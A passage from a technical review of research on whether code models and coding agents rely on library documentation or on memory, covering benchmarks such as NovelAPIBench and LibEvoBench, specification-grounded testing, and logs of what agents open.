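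*CodeUpdateArena* (2024) instead rules out memory by testing models on fictional changes that GPT-4 generated for functions in seven Python packages. No model could have learned these changes before the benchmark came out. NovelAPIBench uses real changes, so its tasks have to be filtered again for every model.

### What three failures show

The three attempts used a temperature of 0.8, a setting that makes the model choose at random among likely tokens instead of always taking the likeliest. If a model solves a task in a share q of its attempts, the chance that it fails all three is

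(1 − q)³

A task that the model solves 20% of the time (q = 20%) has a 51% chance of passing the filter. Three failures on a single task can't rule out a success rate as high as 60% at the 95% confidence level.

In new attempts at the selected tasks without documentation, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 0.8% when it always chose the most likely token, and its pass@5 was 2.1%. These results are more reassuring, because whatever the model remembers about these functions is almost never enough for it to pass.

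The model may still have learned something about these functions. When the prompt added only the function's name, the model passed 20.4% of the tasks. A name does not list the parameters, so the model must have recalled or guessed them. In those cases, it had mainly needed to be told which function to call.

The sizes of the task sets also suggest that the filter selects for more than a model's lack of knowledge. OpenCoder-8B, whose training data ended in late 2023, has 1,691 tasks. Seed-Coder-8B, released in June 2025, has 1,661, although about half of them use functions that had already been released by then. A small model may have learned little about functions that were new at the time, but the similar totals could also come from the rule for passing a task.

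### A program must make the expected call

While a program runs, a monitor records its calls to the target function. The program passes only if it runs without error, calls that function, and makes the same calls to it as the reference solution.

In the pandas task, a program could calculate each rider's average with ordinary pandas code, compare it with 1,800 seconds, flag exactly the right rows, and still fail. A program that gave pandas a `lambda` to evaluate later would also fail, although a `lambda` is arguably a deferred expression too.

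On 348 tasks that the researchers set aside for a later experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B without documentation wrote its own version of the function instead of calling it in 272 cases (78%). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may reject valid alternatives, but their breakdown does not separate working homemade versions from broken ones. The filter uses the same rule, so it selects functions that a model does not call, a larger group than the functions it does not know.

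The rule suits the benchmark's purpose, because a program that avoids a function provides no evidence that the model learned to use it. It also suits a user who has asked for that function, or a team that wants to use the library's maintained code instead of a homemade copy. But if the user only wants to know which riders take long trips, the rule repeats the mistake of treating the gold documents from one solution as the only acceptable ones. Reporting separate scores for correct results and expected calls would show how much working code the monitor rejects.

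Calls to the target function are better evidence that a model relies on documentation when they are counted both with and without it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs called the target function in 5.7% of tasks without documentation and in 89.6% with full documentation. Since only the prompt changed, most of the calls made with documentation must have depended on it.

### Examples helped most

The researchers supplied each kind of information separately and in combination. They then repeated the test with a retriever that had to find the information among the other functions in the same field:

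| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, tasks passed | Supplied directly | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% | – |
| Function name | 20.4% | 8.1% |
| Signature (name and parameters) | 43.0% | 25.6% |
| Description | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% | 26.1% |
| Examples | 67.2% | 44.8% |
| Signature and examples | 69.5% | 49.4% |
| Everything | 71.4% | 51.0% |

With examples alone, the models scored within about four points of their results with the full bundle, and all six did better with examples than with signatures. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found when they deleted the examples from documentation pages. In CloudAPIBench, a list of arguments was almost enough, but the model had to write only a single call.

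The score for descriptions is misleadingly low because a description can explain what a function does without giving the name needed to call it. Real documentation pages include both the description and the name. Adding the description to the signature raised the score from 43.0% to 46.9%.

The examples may also have had an unfair advantage, because GPT-5 mini wrote both the examples and the tasks, and then decided which tasks were solvable. The researchers therefore generated new examples that played no part in building the benchmark. On the 1,617 tasks for which this worked, the score with examples alone fell from 67.8% to 61.0%, still well above the 44.5% for signatures.

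For functions whose parameters had changed, though, the new examples scored eight points lower than signatures. One such function, in the Diffusers library, gained an `output_type` parameter that the task requires. An example that leaves it out looks the same as the old usage. Adding the signature to the new examples raised the score on changed functions by 15 points, compared with two points on entirely new functions.

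A model given full documentation still has to write the rest of the program. With that documentation in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 86.0% of the easy tasks and 44.4% of the hard ones. The 14B and 32B versions passed about 84% and 85% of their own task sets.

### When a retriever has to find the page

With retrieval, the prompt contained five passages of up to 512 words each. For the full bundle, at least one of them was about the right function in 77.4% of the tasks. The score fell by 20.4 points overall, and the published figures allow a rough division of that loss:

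- About 13 points came from tasks where the retriever missed the function. The model passed 1.9% of these, compared with 60.1% when it had the right information.
- About 7 points came from tasks where the retriever found the function. The model passed 65.3% of these, compared with 74.7% when it had the whole bundle and nothing else.

A retrieved passage may contain only part of the information, and the other four passages may describe similar functions. The study does not separate these two causes.

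The model did no worse with wrong passages than with no documentation. Unlike with the common functions in CloudAPIBench, it remembered almost no correct calls that wrong passages could disrupt, so even an inaccurate retriever would be better than none.

### What fine-tuning adds

To see whether training could replace documentation, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on tasks for 722 functions and tested it on 348 tasks for other functions. A second method, RAFT, added documentation to the training prompts, mixed with pages for two irrelevant functions.

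| Tasks passed | Without documentation | With everything |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.3% | 71.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| RAFT | 1.7% | 85.3% |

Training on some functions therefore taught the model almost nothing about others, but it did help the model use documentation. With everything in the prompt, the untrained model still wrote its own version of the function in 24 of the 348 tasks. In one of these tasks, the documentation described a DeepChem function that removes chosen fields from a record, and the model wrote a loop to remove them instead of calling the function. After either kind of training, the model wrote its own version only once.

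Some of this improvement may come from learning the benchmark's rule, because every training solution called the designated function. But that cannot explain all of it, because there were only 23 fewer homemade versions, a difference of less than seven percentage points, and both methods also fixed many errors in the surrounding code.

The first version of the paper reported a much larger gain from ordinary fine-tuning, 63 points. In that version, half of the untrained model's programs failed because of a wrong or missing import, the line that loads a function from its library. The current prompt tells the model to add any import it needs, and such failures have fallen to under 4%. This instruction may have fixed much of what fine-tuning fixed before, although the tasks and the supplied information also changed.

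Training on the target functions themselves worked better, but not well. After extended training, the model passed 97.4% of the tasks it had trained on, but only 19.5% of new tasks for the same functions when it had no documentation. The untrained model passed 65.6% of the new tasks when it had the documentation.

*To See is Not to Master* (2026) reports more encouraging results for training on a particular library. On tasks for ndonnx and Numba, adding four similar worked examples to the prompt improved the untrained models on all 16 measures. Fine-tuning on the collection that supplied the examples did better still on all 16. Gains are harder to get when a task requires more than knowing the right functions. In *KoCo-Bench* (2026), which also tests a field's rules and constraints, fine-tuning and retrieval made only marginal differences, and the best coding agent scored 34.2%.

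### Tests written from a specification

A verifier can also use documents to determine what a program should do, and then accept any program that does it. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measures how much this helps.

Three Claude models wrote small Python functions from short requests that left some cases unstated. One function, `clamp(x, lo, hi)`, limits a number to a range. A typical answer was `max(lo, min(x, hi))`, which works unless `lo` is greater than `hi`. The specification requires an error in that case, but the request did not mention it.

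Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests, and any failures led to an attempt at repair. In one condition it saw only the request, with an instruction to include invalid inputs and edge cases. In the other it also saw the specification as a list of about five rules and wrote one test per rule. The number of tests was the same in both, and a separate set of hidden tests judged the final programs:

| Programs correct | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
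|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 38% | 38% | 54% |
| Tests from the request | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Tests from the specification | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gain of 38 percentage points corresponds to nine more correct programs out of 24 for each model, and those 24 programs cover only eight tasks. On four further tasks the gain was similar, with the share of correct programs rising from 25% to 61%.

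The content of the specification mattered much more than its format. The tests caught all 30 faulty programs written by Haiku and Sonnet when the tester had the list of rules, and 27 when it had the same rules written as a paragraph. The tests caught only 2 when the tester had to plan its own list from the request alone. Removing the rules about invalid input from the specification reduced the number caught from 30 to 6. These tests are therefore grounded in the same sense that code can be, because changing the document changes what they check.

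The comparison may be unfair because only one tester saw the rules behind the hidden tests. Haeri and Ghelichi reply that the hidden tests are broader than the rules, and the score of 61% on the further tasks confirms that the two are not identical. The gain still depends on how much the requests leave out. On problems from HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval with detailed descriptions, tests written from a specification caught 13 of 22 faulty programs, while tests written from the description alone caught 14.

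A verifier without the specification also rejects working code, because it has to guess the expected result. The researchers showed this with eight functions from Python's standard library, using the real functions to determine the correct answers. They gave the functions neutral names in the descriptions because the models had reproduced them almost perfectly when the request included their real names. Tests written without the specification rejected correct programs in 23 of 34 checks (68%), while tests written from the specification rejected none.

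Without the specification, the tester caught 7 of 24 faulty programs when it could not see the code. When it could see the code, it caught none, because it took the faulty behaviour as intended. With the specification, it caught all 24 whether or not it could see the code.

A model could not reliably fill the gap by writing the rules itself, either. Tests based on rules that Sonnet derived from the requests caught 47% of the faulty programs. When Sonnet was asked for error and boundary conditions, the tests caught all the faulty programs but also rejected a third of the correct ones. One invented rule required Roman numerals to be in capitals.

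Unlike RaCGEval's verifier, tests of this kind can accept working code that a model wrote from memory when the supplied page was irrelevant. They also accept a correct result however the code reaches it, which NovelAPIBench's monitor does not. But they need finished code to run, so they cannot save the computation used to generate it, and they need a document that states the expected behaviour in detail.

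Such documents may be hard to find. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) inspected developers' documentation for a sample of projects and judged it "severely underspecified" for writing tests. It had a coding agent write fuller specifications based on tests of each program's observed behaviour, but this method can also record a program's bugs as requirements. Model-written specifications can also be too strict. In *CodeSpecBench* (2026), rules that rejected legitimate outputs made up 18.7% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's errors on whole projects.

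An outdated specification would cause the same kind of error. Tests written from an older pandas page would require a `groupby` result to include categories with no rows, so a program that correctly follows the pandas 3.0 default would fail.

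## Whether models notice that they need the documentation

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided whether to put documentation in the prompt. A coding agent usually makes that decision itself, and it opens a documentation page only if something prompts it to. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent with outdated knowledge has no reason to look. They tested models almost entirely without tools, so supporting their argument also requires evidence about what agents open.

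### Functions that change and functions that do not

The benchmark covers 29 versions of three Python libraries: PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. For each version, the researchers compared the official documentation with the installed package to determine which functions existed and which parameters they took. They called a function *stable* if its signature was the same in every version covered, and *evolving* if it was added, removed or given a different signature between versions. Depending on the library, 33% to 71% of functions were evolving.

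The main task used code from public projects that require one exact version of a library. The researchers removed a library call and asked a model to fill the gap. In one example, the program prints "Compiling model ..." and continues with `model = torch.`, and the missing function is `compile`. The prompts came in four levels:

| Level | The prompt contains | The score depends on |
|---|---|---|
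| L0 | The unfinished code | The function's name |
| L1 | The code and a description of the function, with its name removed | The function's name |
| L2 | The same as L1, plus the library version | The function's name |
| L3 | The code, the function's name and the library version | The parameters |

Two other tasks left out the code. In one, the model had to name a function from its description, such as SciPy's `ifht` from "Compute the inverse fast Hankel transform". In the other, it had to write a function's full signature for a given version.

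All 13 models did worse on evolving functions than on stable ones. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 points out of 100 on stable functions and 86.1 on evolving ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3 and 82.4. The gap was widest for recent versions. On PyTorch, Sonnet 4.6's gap grew from 5.6 points for the oldest version to 11.5 for the newest, and GPT-5.1's grew from 7.5 to 24.8. Letting these models reason before answering raised their scores, but the gap still widened at about the same rate.

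GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 show the same pattern even though their knowledge cutoffs are later than every version in the benchmark, so training dates do not explain it. Cipollone and colleagues attribute it to how much code for each version existed at the time of training, which fits the earlier finding that models recall common cloud functions better than rare ones. Part of the decline may therefore come from unfamiliarity with new functions rather than confusion between versions. Scores on stable functions stayed level across versions, as expected, because the right answer is the same for all of them.

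### What the description and the version number added

Adding the description raised accuracy by 10–20 points. The description was only a small part of a documentation page, although the paper's abstract presents the gain as a benefit of "relevant documentation". The researchers kept up to 600 characters of the opening summary and removed the signature, the function's name and any mention of a version. The remaining text described what the missing call should do, but not which parameters the function takes or how they had changed.

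The gain therefore shows that a model finds the right function more easily when given the programmer's intent, but not that documentation corrects outdated knowledge. The study of real library updates tested the second claim more directly, because its prompts contained the current signatures.

Adding the version number gave no measurable gain overall. For evolving PyTorch functions, the change ranged from −0.1 to +1.6 points for three models without reasoning, and from +1.7 to +2.8 points with reasoning. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the models are "version-oblivious", meaning they cannot adapt their answers to a version even when told which one to use.

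This conclusion may be too strong. Including a version number in the prompt can correct a function's name only if the model would otherwise have used a name from the wrong version, and the models rarely did. They confused versions more often when recalling parameters, but every prompt that tested parameters already included the version number. The study therefore cannot show how much the number helps with parameters, where it is most likely to matter.

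### Anachronistic errors

The benchmark sorts wrong answers by looking them up in its record of each library. An *anachronistic* answer names something that exists in another version of the library but not in the requested one. For example, `df.applymap` would be anachronistic in pandas 3.0, and so would `df.map` in pandas 2.0, which predates that name. An *invalid* answer names a function that exists in the requested version but isn't the expected one. An *unknown* answer names something not found in any recorded version.

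These are the error rates for evolving PyTorch functions. The first three rows give shares of the calls at level L2, and the last two give shares of the parameters that the model wrote:

| | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid function | 5.1% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| Anachronistic function | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Unknown function | 3.7% | 11.8% | 15.9% | 18.3% |
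| Anachronistic parameters, in a call | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Anachronistic parameters, in a full signature | 6.3% | 6.8% | 12.2% | 10.8% |

Anachronistic parameters were common only when a model had to list a whole signature. A call in real code usually needs only a few parameters, so a model can leave out any it is unsure of. The recitation task therefore reveals outdated knowledge that would rarely affect a typical program.

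The benchmark's overall score combines these results. If S is a model's score on stable functions and E its score on evolving ones, then

balance = 2 × S × E / (S + E)

overall score = average balance − 0.5 × (standard deviation of E across versions) − 0.5 × (anachronistic error rate)

The balance is high only if both S and E are high. GPT-5.4 came first with 86.0, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 85.1. The last term lowered the models' scores by only 0.9 to 1.8 points, which implies an average anachronistic error rate of about 2–4%.

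### Why outdated knowledge might go unnoticed

An agent writes many library calls in one pass and cannot look up each one. Cipollone and colleagues argue that it consults documentation or inspects the installed package only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. If it does not recognise that a function has changed, it writes the familiar call without checking. If that call still runs, no later step reveals the problem either.

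The first part fits Elbadry and colleagues' finding that a model's uncertainty is a poor sign of outdated knowledge. This also limits how well retrieval triggered by low confidence can work.

The second part applies only to some errors. Calling an unknown function normally crashes the program, which alerts the agent to the problem. For Sonnet 4.6, these errors outnumbered the invalid functions, which exist and may run without an error. Some answers marked invalid may also have been good, because the benchmark accepts only the function that the original programmer used. The argument fits best when an old function still runs after its developers have dropped it from the documentation, a case that the benchmark counts as anachronistic.

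The researchers tested the argument directly only once. They gave Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool and let it reason through 16,444 PyTorch prompts that stated the required version. It never used the tool. In the main tests, without reasoning, it had missed the expected function in about a fifth of such tasks, so searching was presumably warranted in many of them. But the instructions told the model to output only the missing code, which may have discouraged searching. An agent working on a whole project has more freedom and benefits more from looking things up.

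### What agents open in real sessions

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) analysed 557 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents. The sessions contained 94,813 events, such as reading a file, editing code or running a test. Only 3,033 events (3.2%) involved documentation, and 43% of the sessions had no such events.

Most of these documents were written for or by agents. Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` made up 35.4% of the documentation events, and the agents' own plans and notes another 25.1%. API references accounted for 40 events, or 1.3%. Agents consulted the reference in 37 of these events, or about once every 15 sessions.

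Agents edited code immediately after only 3 of 1,328 document reads. This figure can mislead because the next event was often another document (27%) or a reasoning step (25%), and an edit could follow soon afterwards. Within three events of consulting a document, agents edited code 23.2% of the time, compared with 22.1% at other points in the sessions.

Consultations were more common at some stages of the work than at others, so Gao and Chen also adjusted for the stage, the position in the session, the session's length and the type of agent. With this adjustment, the odds of a code edit were 1.33 times as high after a consultation (95% interval 1.09 to 1.62). They regard the link as unresolved because the two analyses disagree. The adjusted figure seems the better guide, but it covers all kinds of documents, and 57% of the consultations were of instruction files and notes, so it is very weak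 evidence about API references.

The sessions also show that agents rarely turn first to documentation after an error, although an error should be a clear sign that they are missing something. In 2,034 failures, the agent's first step was to read documentation in 5.4% of cases, read code in 31.0%, retry the same action in 19.9% and edit the code directly in 15.3%. So an agent may not consult the documentation even when its outdated code crashes.

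None of this proves that the agents wrote library calls from memory. No log can show when a model uses knowledge in its weights, and these logs record only files in the project, so they omit any website that an agent read. They also miss comments inside source code, which in Python often contain the same text as the official documentation page. An agent that opened the source of a pandas function could have read its full description, and the study would have counted this as reading code.

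The logs also do not show how many sessions needed an API reference. Fixing a typing error, for example, does not require one. The library upgrades tested by Luo, He and colleagues are more informative because every task involved a changed library. GPT-5.5 still seldom consulted the documentation in those tests.

Even the recorded part may be incomplete. One type of agent at first appeared to have opened no documents because it read files through shell commands that the researchers' software did not yet interpret. A language model also categorized the ambiguous files, and nobody checked its labels by hand.

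### Documentation on the same machine

*Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of coding from memory. The paper mainly studies libraries that agents create, but one experiment uses 15 established libraries, including pandas. The agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, had no internet access. Each library's documentation, examples and source code were in a folder on the same machine, and the researchers logged every command that accessed that folder.

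The researchers used four prompts. In the shortest, they asked the agent to use the library and write little code. In the next, they suggested reading the documentation first, and in the most detailed, they set out a procedure for matching each requirement to a library function.

| GPT-5.6 Luna | Shortest prompt | Reading suggested | More detailed | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never touched the library folder | 23.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
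| Read documentation or examples before writing code | 13% | 88% | 87% | 100% |
| Used the library features in the expert solution | 55% | 64% | 74% | 78% |
| Tests passed | 85.9% | 87.3% | 85.7% | 84.5% |

With the shortest prompt, the agent never looked in the folder in almost a quarter of its attempts, yet 92% of the programs from those attempts used the library. So it wrote library code without first looking at the library in about a fifth of all attempts. In another 24% of all attempts, it only listed the files or checked the version number.

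The agent ignored the folder only for well-known libraries. It did so, for example, in 76% of the pandas tasks and 85% of the tasks for Beautiful Soup, a tool for reading web pages. This fits the idea that an agent looks things up when a library is unfamiliar. That is sensible if the library has not changed, but an agent that skips the pandas documentation would discover a change such as the removal of `applymap` only when the code crashed.

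When agents did search the folder, they still relied on memory. Between 64% and 87% of their search terms looked like names from code, and only 16–20% shared a word with the task. Orlanski and colleagues conclude that agents "verify the API they remember". Such a search can confirm a function the model half remembers, but it rarely turns up one the model doesn't know. With the shortest prompt, 36% of the library features in the expert solutions never appeared in anything the agent read.

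An agent can also decide too soon that a feature does not exist. One task needed a search library to match different forms of the same word (stemming). With its reasoning effort set to low, Luna searched for "Stemmer" but displayed only the first 100 lines of results, which cut off the relevant part. It concluded that the library had no stemming and scored zero. All six attempts at higher effort settings used the built-in feature and scored between 79 and 96.

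More reading did not raise the share of tests passed. The researchers had chosen problems that an agent could solve without any library, and with none available Luna passed 86.1% of the tests. The code did become shorter and simpler, which the tests did not measure. On a scale where 100 means as short and simple as the expert's program, the average rose from 48.7 with the shortest prompt to 60.4 with the full procedure. The longer prompts also required short programs, so the extra reading may not account for all of the improvement.

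### Optional and always-present documentation

Another way to supply documentation is an *agent skill*, a folder of instructions that an agent can open when it needs them. The agent first sees only the skill's name and a short description, and decides from these whether to read the rest. In contrast, the whole text of an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md` is in the prompt from the start.

Vercel, the company that develops the web framework Next.js, compared the two. For Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, it tested an agent on features that were new in Next.js 16:

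| | Overall pass rate | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% | 63% |
| Optional documentation skill | 53% | 58% |
| Optional skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% | 84% |
| Documentation index always in the prompt | 100% | 100% |

When the agent could choose whether to open the skill, it didn't do so in 56% of cases, and its pass rate was the same as with no documentation. The features were new but Next.js was not, so the agent may have judged whether it knew the features by how familiar the framework was. If so, an agent is most likely to miss that it needs help when it is using new features of a well-known library.

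Vercel does not give the number of tasks, but the percentages in the table all fit 19 tasks, with 10, 10, 15 and 19 passes. The company was also testing its own product. The agent passed about half the tasks without documentation, although Vercel had chosen features it believed were missing from the model's training data, so some tasks may have been solvable without knowing those features.

The comparison is also less direct than it appears. The always-present text was an index of file names, so the agent still had to open the pages it wanted. The index came with an instruction to prefer retrieved information over training knowledge, which may have mattered as much as the index.

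With an explicit instruction, the agent opened the skill more than 95% of the time but still failed a fifth of the tasks, so failure to open the documentation does not explain the whole difference either. The wording of the instruction also affected the result. When told it must use the skill, the agent read the documentation first and sometimes overlooked what the project required. In one task, it wrote the page correctly but missed a necessary change to the project's settings. It did better when told to explore the project first.

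Project rules allow a cleaner comparison than API documentation. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took rules that developers had added to real skills, such as an instruction to run a particular command, and wrote requests to which each rule applied. They measured how much more often agents took the required action with the new version of the skill than with the old one. The increase averaged 23 percentage points when the skill's full text was in the prompt and 12 when the agent had to choose to open it.

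The models behind this average differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 19 points whether the text was optional or always included, while three open-weight models kept only about 38% of their gain when it was optional. Making documentation optional may therefore hurt stronger agents less, although the evidence for that comes from one model. Always including the text also has a drawback, since loading a skill increased the number of tokens an agent processed by 50% on average.

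Leaving a document closed is not always a mistake. In a small test in *mimeo* (2026), which turns the public writings of AI researchers into skills, agents opened the available skill in 5 of 16 runs. Their answers were about as complete as when the text was always in the prompt, so they evidently did not need it for those tasks.

All of these tests run each task at most a few times, so they give only a rough idea of how consistently an agent opens documents. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan 20,400 trials to measure this more precisely. They will repeat identical tasks with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and vary the skill's description, the number of other skills and the wording of the request. They record opening the skill separately from finishing the task, because an agent can finish without the skill. Small failure rates add up in longer jobs. For example, an agent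 that needs four skills and opens each with an independent probability of 0.6 opens all four only 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the time.

### Reading a page without changing the plan

An agent may open the right page too late. In 2026, two Microsoft employees who help outside developers use the company's products described how agents handle documentation. Their accounts are practitioners' reports, based on little or no measurement.

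Microsoft's *How AI coding agents actually use your technology* (2026) makes an argument similar to LibEvoBench's. An agent that is confident in its knowledge skips the documentation tools, even when their descriptions match the task. The problem is worst when the model learned an older version of the technology, a case the report calls "high confidence, stale information".

Unfamiliar technology does not necessarily make an agent more careful. According to Microsoft's *When the model has never seen your code* (2026), a model that meets a company's private library usually imitates the most similar public library in its training data instead of pausing or asking for documentation. In the report's example, the model writes code for an invented login library in the style of a common public standard. GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, always looked at the less familiar libraries, but it had been told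 to use them and had their files available.

Microsoft's *Your agent already has a plan* (2026) describes a small test in which an agent had to upgrade a project built with SharePoint Framework, a Microsoft tool for extending SharePoint websites. The agent usually changed the version numbers in a file called `package.json`, which is not enough. The documentation recommended a command that carries out the whole upgrade, but the agent used it in only one of five runs. After the author added a warning that editing `package.json` alone would make the build fail, the agent used the command in all five runs.

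The author argues that an agent forms a plan from its training before it reads anything, and drops the plan only if it reads that the plan will fail. The runs are consistent with this, but the warning also included a useful fact missing from the recommendation, that the obvious alternative breaks the build. That fact would have given even a reader with no plan more reason to choose the command. Separating the two explanations would require recording the agent's plan before it opens the page, then comparing a warning about that plan with an equally informative warning about a different one.
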